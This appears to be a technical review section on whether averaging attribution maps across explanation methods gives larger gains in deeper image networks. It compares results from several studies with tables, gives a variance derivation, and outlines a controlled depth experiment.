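Woerl and colleagues measured the effect of depth in trained networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the part of an attribution map that stays the same across retraining with the part that varies. They trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of low-resolution pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 20 copies of each design. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters in the first layer.

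Greater depth consistently lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient maps. Widening the networks raised the ratio roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, so going from 4 filters to 128 would multiply it by about 5.7. The team attributes this to wide networks averaging over many parallel computations. Making the networks non-linear lowered the ratio most, whether with ReLUs or with max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood.

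In larger networks, the effect of depth varies with the attribution method. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios for two residual networks. Higher values mean the maps are more stable under retraining.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
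| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The deeper network has the lower ratio in 11 of the 16 comparisons, including all those for the input gradient, SHAP and DeepLIFT. But Grad-CAM at the last layer is more stable with the deeper network on Imagenette, where its ratio rises from 2.36 to 3.17. ResNet101 is also wider than ResNet18, with 2,048 feature maps in its last layer compared with 512, and this extra width may have offset part of the effect of depth.

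### Noise that averaging can't remove

Suppose that $J$ maps have errors of equal variance $v$, and that the errors of any two maps have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\big(Jv+J(J-1)rv\big)=v\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{J}\Big).$$

The average therefore keeps a share $r+(1-r)/J$ of the original variance. With five members, that is 0.68 if $r=0.6$ and 0.36 if $r=0.2$. The share depends on how strongly the methods' errors are correlated but not on $v$, so doubling the noise in every map leaves the proportional gain unchanged.

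The absolute gain grows with the noise if the correlation stays the same, but a higher correlation can cancel the increase. If a shallow network has $v=1$ and $r=0.2$, averaging five maps lowers the variance from 1 to 0.36, a gain of 0.64. If a deeper network has twice the noise and a correlation of 0.6, averaging five maps lowers the variance from 2 to 1.36, which is also a gain of 0.64.

The noise that Woerl and colleagues measured comes from training, so all the methods applied to one network share it. If one training run happens to produce a network that recognises dogs by their ears, all five methods explain that same network, and averaging their maps does not remove the focus on ears. The lower signal-to-noise ratio of deep networks is therefore no reason to expect a larger gain from averaging across methods.

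*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), which studies tabular data, also concludes that inaccurate feature importance comes mainly from the model's estimation error rather than from errors in the explanation. Combining several models before computing importance gave better results than averaging the separate models' importance scores. The analysis leaves out gradient-based attribution, so it supports this conclusion for image networks only by analogy.

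Shattering could still make aggregation more useful in deep networks by lowering $r$. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients take gradients at different versions of the image. If these gradients become less alike with depth, the three methods' errors should as well. Shortcuts would weaken this effect, so the gain should be largest in deep networks without them and smaller in ResNets. These studies didn't measure how $r$ changes with depth, so this is a conjecture.

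### Gains on the five ImageNet networks

Rieger and Hansen based their hypothesis on the region-removal scores of five pretrained networks. AGG-Var divides the average map by the disagreement between methods. The next table shows its gain on each network, in points on the score's scale of 0 to 100.

| Network | Best member | Its score | AGG-Var | Gain over best member | Gain over average member |
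|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Guided Backpropagation | 80.9 | 81.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.7 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 80.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Whether the gain grows with complexity depends partly on how complexity is measured. ResNet101 has the most layers and the largest gain. But VGG19 has about 144 million parameters, more than three times as many as ResNet101, and its gain over the best member is only 0.6. The networks also differ in filter size, in whether they have shortcuts, and in how they reduce image resolution.

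Only the two ResNets allow a reasonably clean comparison, because they use the same kind of block at the same widths and ResNet101 just repeats one stage more often. The aggregate's gain over the best single method rose from 0.1 points on ResNet50 to 3.4 on ResNet101, mostly because the best single method did worse. The aggregate's score rose only from 81.0 to 81.2, while the best single score fell from 80.9 for Guided Backpropagation to 77.8 for Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation scored 77.6 on ResNet101.

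The other four members lost only 0.3 points on average. If Guided Backpropagation stays in the aggregate but is excluded from the methods the aggregate is compared with, the gain over the best remaining method is 2.5 points on ResNet50 and 3.4 on ResNet101, an increase of 0.9 points instead of 3.3. One reason to compare them this way is that Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when other researchers randomised a network's weights. The smaller increase still agrees with the hypothesis, but it comes from a single trained copy of each network, and a second ResNet101 might give a different result.

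Guided Backpropagation did best on ResNet50, but a user who chose it for that reason would have lost 3.3 points by moving to ResNet101. With AGG-Var, the user would have lost none. Aggregation would have this advantage even if depth did not affect the quality of the aggregate.

If aggregation helps more on ResNet101 than on ResNet50 because the attribution methods disagree more, their maps should differ more on ResNet101. Rieger and Hansen could have measured this difference from the maps they had already computed, but they don't report it for each network.

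### Digits and clothing

For simple tasks, Rieger and Hansen used MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They trained the same small network on each dataset, with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 92.5 per cent on FashionMNIST.

They judged the maps with Sensitivity-n instead of the region-removal score. Sensitivity-n removes a random set of $n$ pixels and measures how well their summed attribution predicts the fall in the output. For each of 1,000 test images, they drew 100 sets at each of 15 sizes between 10 and 780 pixels and computed the correlation at each size. A good map keeps a high correlation as $n$ increases.

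Both aggregates outperformed every individual method on FashionMNIST, but on MNIST, AGG-Mean tied with Guided Backpropagation for first place. Rieger and Hansen concluded that aggregation seems to help less on easy, low-dimensional tasks, and suggested that the methods' attributions have less room to differ on them.

But this experiment used different data, a different network and a different measure from the one on ImageNet. Gains in correlation and gains in removal score are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, two of the strongest methods on ImageNet, were also considerably worse than the others on both small datasets. Grad-CAM may have done poorly because the network's last convolutional layer is only its second layer and has learned little about whole objects. A lack of disagreement between methods is unlikely to explain the small gain, because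 methods that score so differently can't be producing the same maps. A simpler explanation is that two of the five methods in the equally weighted average were weak.

MNIST and FashionMNIST make a better comparison, because the network and the measure are the same for both. Aggregation did better on FashionMNIST, the harder task, which favours the hypothesis. However, the evidence is weak because Sensitivity-n works poorly on MNIST. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and the test removes a pixel by setting it to black. This does not change pixels that are already black, and blackening part of a digit can turn it into a different digit. Rieger and Hansen themselves note that the measure is less reliable on MNIST.

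### Robustness on other architectures

Decker and colleagues computed both simple aggregates on five architectures, which allows another comparison. They measured Average-Sensitivity, the typical change in a map when slight noise is added to the image. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows how much higher or lower Average-Sensitivity was for an aggregate than for single methods. A minus sign means the aggregate was more robust.

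| Network | AGG-Var against average member | AGG-Var against best member | Optimised weights against best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | −30% | +14% | −15% |
| VGG16 | −28% | +13% | −18% |
| AlexNet | −30% | +11% | −19% |
| ResNet18 | −33% | +7% | −15% |
| MobileNetV2 | −37% | −24% | −32% |

AGG-Var beat the best single method only on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Across the four convolutional networks, the gain over the average member shrinks steadily as the number of parameters grows, from MobileNetV2 (about 3.5 million) through ResNet18 (12 million) and AlexNet (61 million) to VGG16 (138 million). But the gain mostly grows with the number of layers, which ranges from 8 in AlexNet to more than 50 in MobileNetV2. The table is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if complexity means depth rather than size, and the four networks differ in too many other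 ways to establish which measure is the right one.

As with ResNet101, the large gain over the best member appears where Guided Backpropagation does badly. Its Average-Sensitivity is 0.83 on MobileNetV2 but between 0.43 and 0.52 on the other three convolutional networks. One possible reason is that MobileNetV2 uses a version of the ReLU that caps values at 6. Software that modifies only ordinary ReLUs would leave the backward pass unchanged, so the result would be close to a plain gradient.

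The ranking of the networks by gain also changes with the measure. When Decker and colleagues chose the weights for faithfulness, Infidelity on MobileNetV2 was 7 per cent lower than with the best single method, the smallest gain among the five networks in that test. The reduction was 11 per cent on ResNet18, 8 per cent on the much deeper DenseNet121 and 13 per cent on the small transformer DeiT, the largest gain. These percentages come from a different set of methods, but they do not suggest that depth increases the gain in faithfulness.

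### Combining layers in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Aggregation can also combine maps from several layers of one network. In the only direct comparison covered here, the deeper network benefited less. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) computed a map at each layer by multiplying every activation by its gradient and summing the products at each position. She then took absolute values, enlarged the maps to the size of the image, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and averaged them from the last layer downwards.

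The test removes the least important pixels first and stops when the predicted class changes. With a good map, more of the image can be removed before the class changes. Because removing pixels in any order eventually changes the prediction, Grabska-Barwińska repeated the test with maps that the same method had produced for other images, and measured how much better the image's own map performed.

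In VGG-16, averaging the maps from every layer except the one at the input pixels worked best. In ResNet-50, averaging only the top two layers worked best. This average distinguished the right map from the wrong ones about as well as the best single layer did, and it was better at finding pixels the network did not need. Adding more layers made the results slightly worse.

Grabska-Barwińska suspects that the difference comes from how the two networks reduce resolution, and recommends max-pooling, which VGG-16 uses throughout. Shortcuts and layer sizes might also contribute. Large areas of ResNet-50's maps also switched between positive and negative from layer to layer. Retraining the network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer) stopped the switching but didn't improve the best maps, so the switching probably doesn't limit their quality.

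The result fits the general rule that an ensemble member is useful only if it differs enough from the others to make up for its own errors. The lower layers of VGG-16 seem to meet this condition, but those of ResNet-50 don't. The result provides little evidence about combining different methods at full depth, where every member uses the whole network.

### What a controlled test would need

Cedro and Chlebus (2026) come closest to a controlled depth sweep, though they study attribution methods individually. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, they trained four ResNets and three DenseNets of different depths from scratch, with three random seeds each, and applied five attribution methods to every network. They used lung X-rays with and without COVID-19, photographs of pets, and X-rays of collapsed lungs. They also tested four pretrained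 networks, including two vision transformers.

For an annotated region of n pixels, their main measure is the fraction of the n top-ranked pixels that fall inside the region. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers. The table gives the results for two of the methods on the ResNets.

| Network | COVID-19, Saliency | COVID-19, Grad-CAM | Pets, Saliency | Pets, Grad-CAM |
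|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random ranking | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Saliency hardly changed with depth. Grad-CAM got slightly worse from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 and slightly better from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101. Across all methods and datasets, Cedro and Chlebus found no consistent benefit from greater depth or more parameters. Their hardest task was identifying collapsed lungs, where the networks had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.87 and every attribution method scored close to zero. These low scores don't show that harder tasks produce worse maps, because the annotated regions cover only 1.4 per cent of the image and a random ranking would also score close to zero.

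The study measures agreement with human annotations, not faithfulness, and includes no aggregates. Adding them would be easy, because averaging the five maps of each image requires no new training. The useful comparisons would be ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, since the type of block changes between 34 and 50 layers.

A full test would have to separate depth from size. Nishankar and colleagues, whose networks also differed in both, left a sweep with a fixed number of parameters to future work. That sweep alone wouldn't be enough, because a deeper network with the same number of parameters must be narrower, and Woerl and colleagues found that narrower networks have noisier maps. The test would also need a series of networks with a fixed width, in which the number of parameters grows with depth. Training both series with and without shortcuts would show whether shattered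 gradients play a part.

Differences in accuracy can also confound comparisons between network depths. On the collapsed lungs, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.77, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both reached 0.86, so a difference in the ResNet-50's maps might only reflect a poorer classifier. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares occlusion maps at matched levels of accuracy. Attribution tended to be spread slightly more widely over the image in shallower networks, but the paper leaves a more controlled study to later work.

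An experimenter could vary the task without changing the images by changing their labels. The pet photographs, for instance, show 37 breeds, so they can be used for an easy task (cat or dog) and a hard one (naming the breed). The measure and the set of methods would stay the same, and the set should include some methods that don't use gradients.

The experimenter should record the correlation between the methods' errors as well as the gain. This doesn't require knowing the true map, because Decker and colleagues already compute the covariance of the methods' errors on Infidelity to choose their weights. If the hypothesis is right for the reason Rieger and Hansen give, greater depth should make the errors either less correlated, or larger but no more correlated. If the gain over the best member grows only because one strong method fails, as between the two ResNets, the aggregate hasn't improved.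 The best member should also be chosen on separate images, because choosing it on the test images overstates its performance.

Training enough networks to compare depths would be feasible on small datasets. If the gain varied by about one point between training runs, an experiment would need about 16 networks at each depth to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two depths. At the training times Cedro and Chlebus report for the pet photographs, training 16 copies of each of their four ResNets would take about 62 hours.
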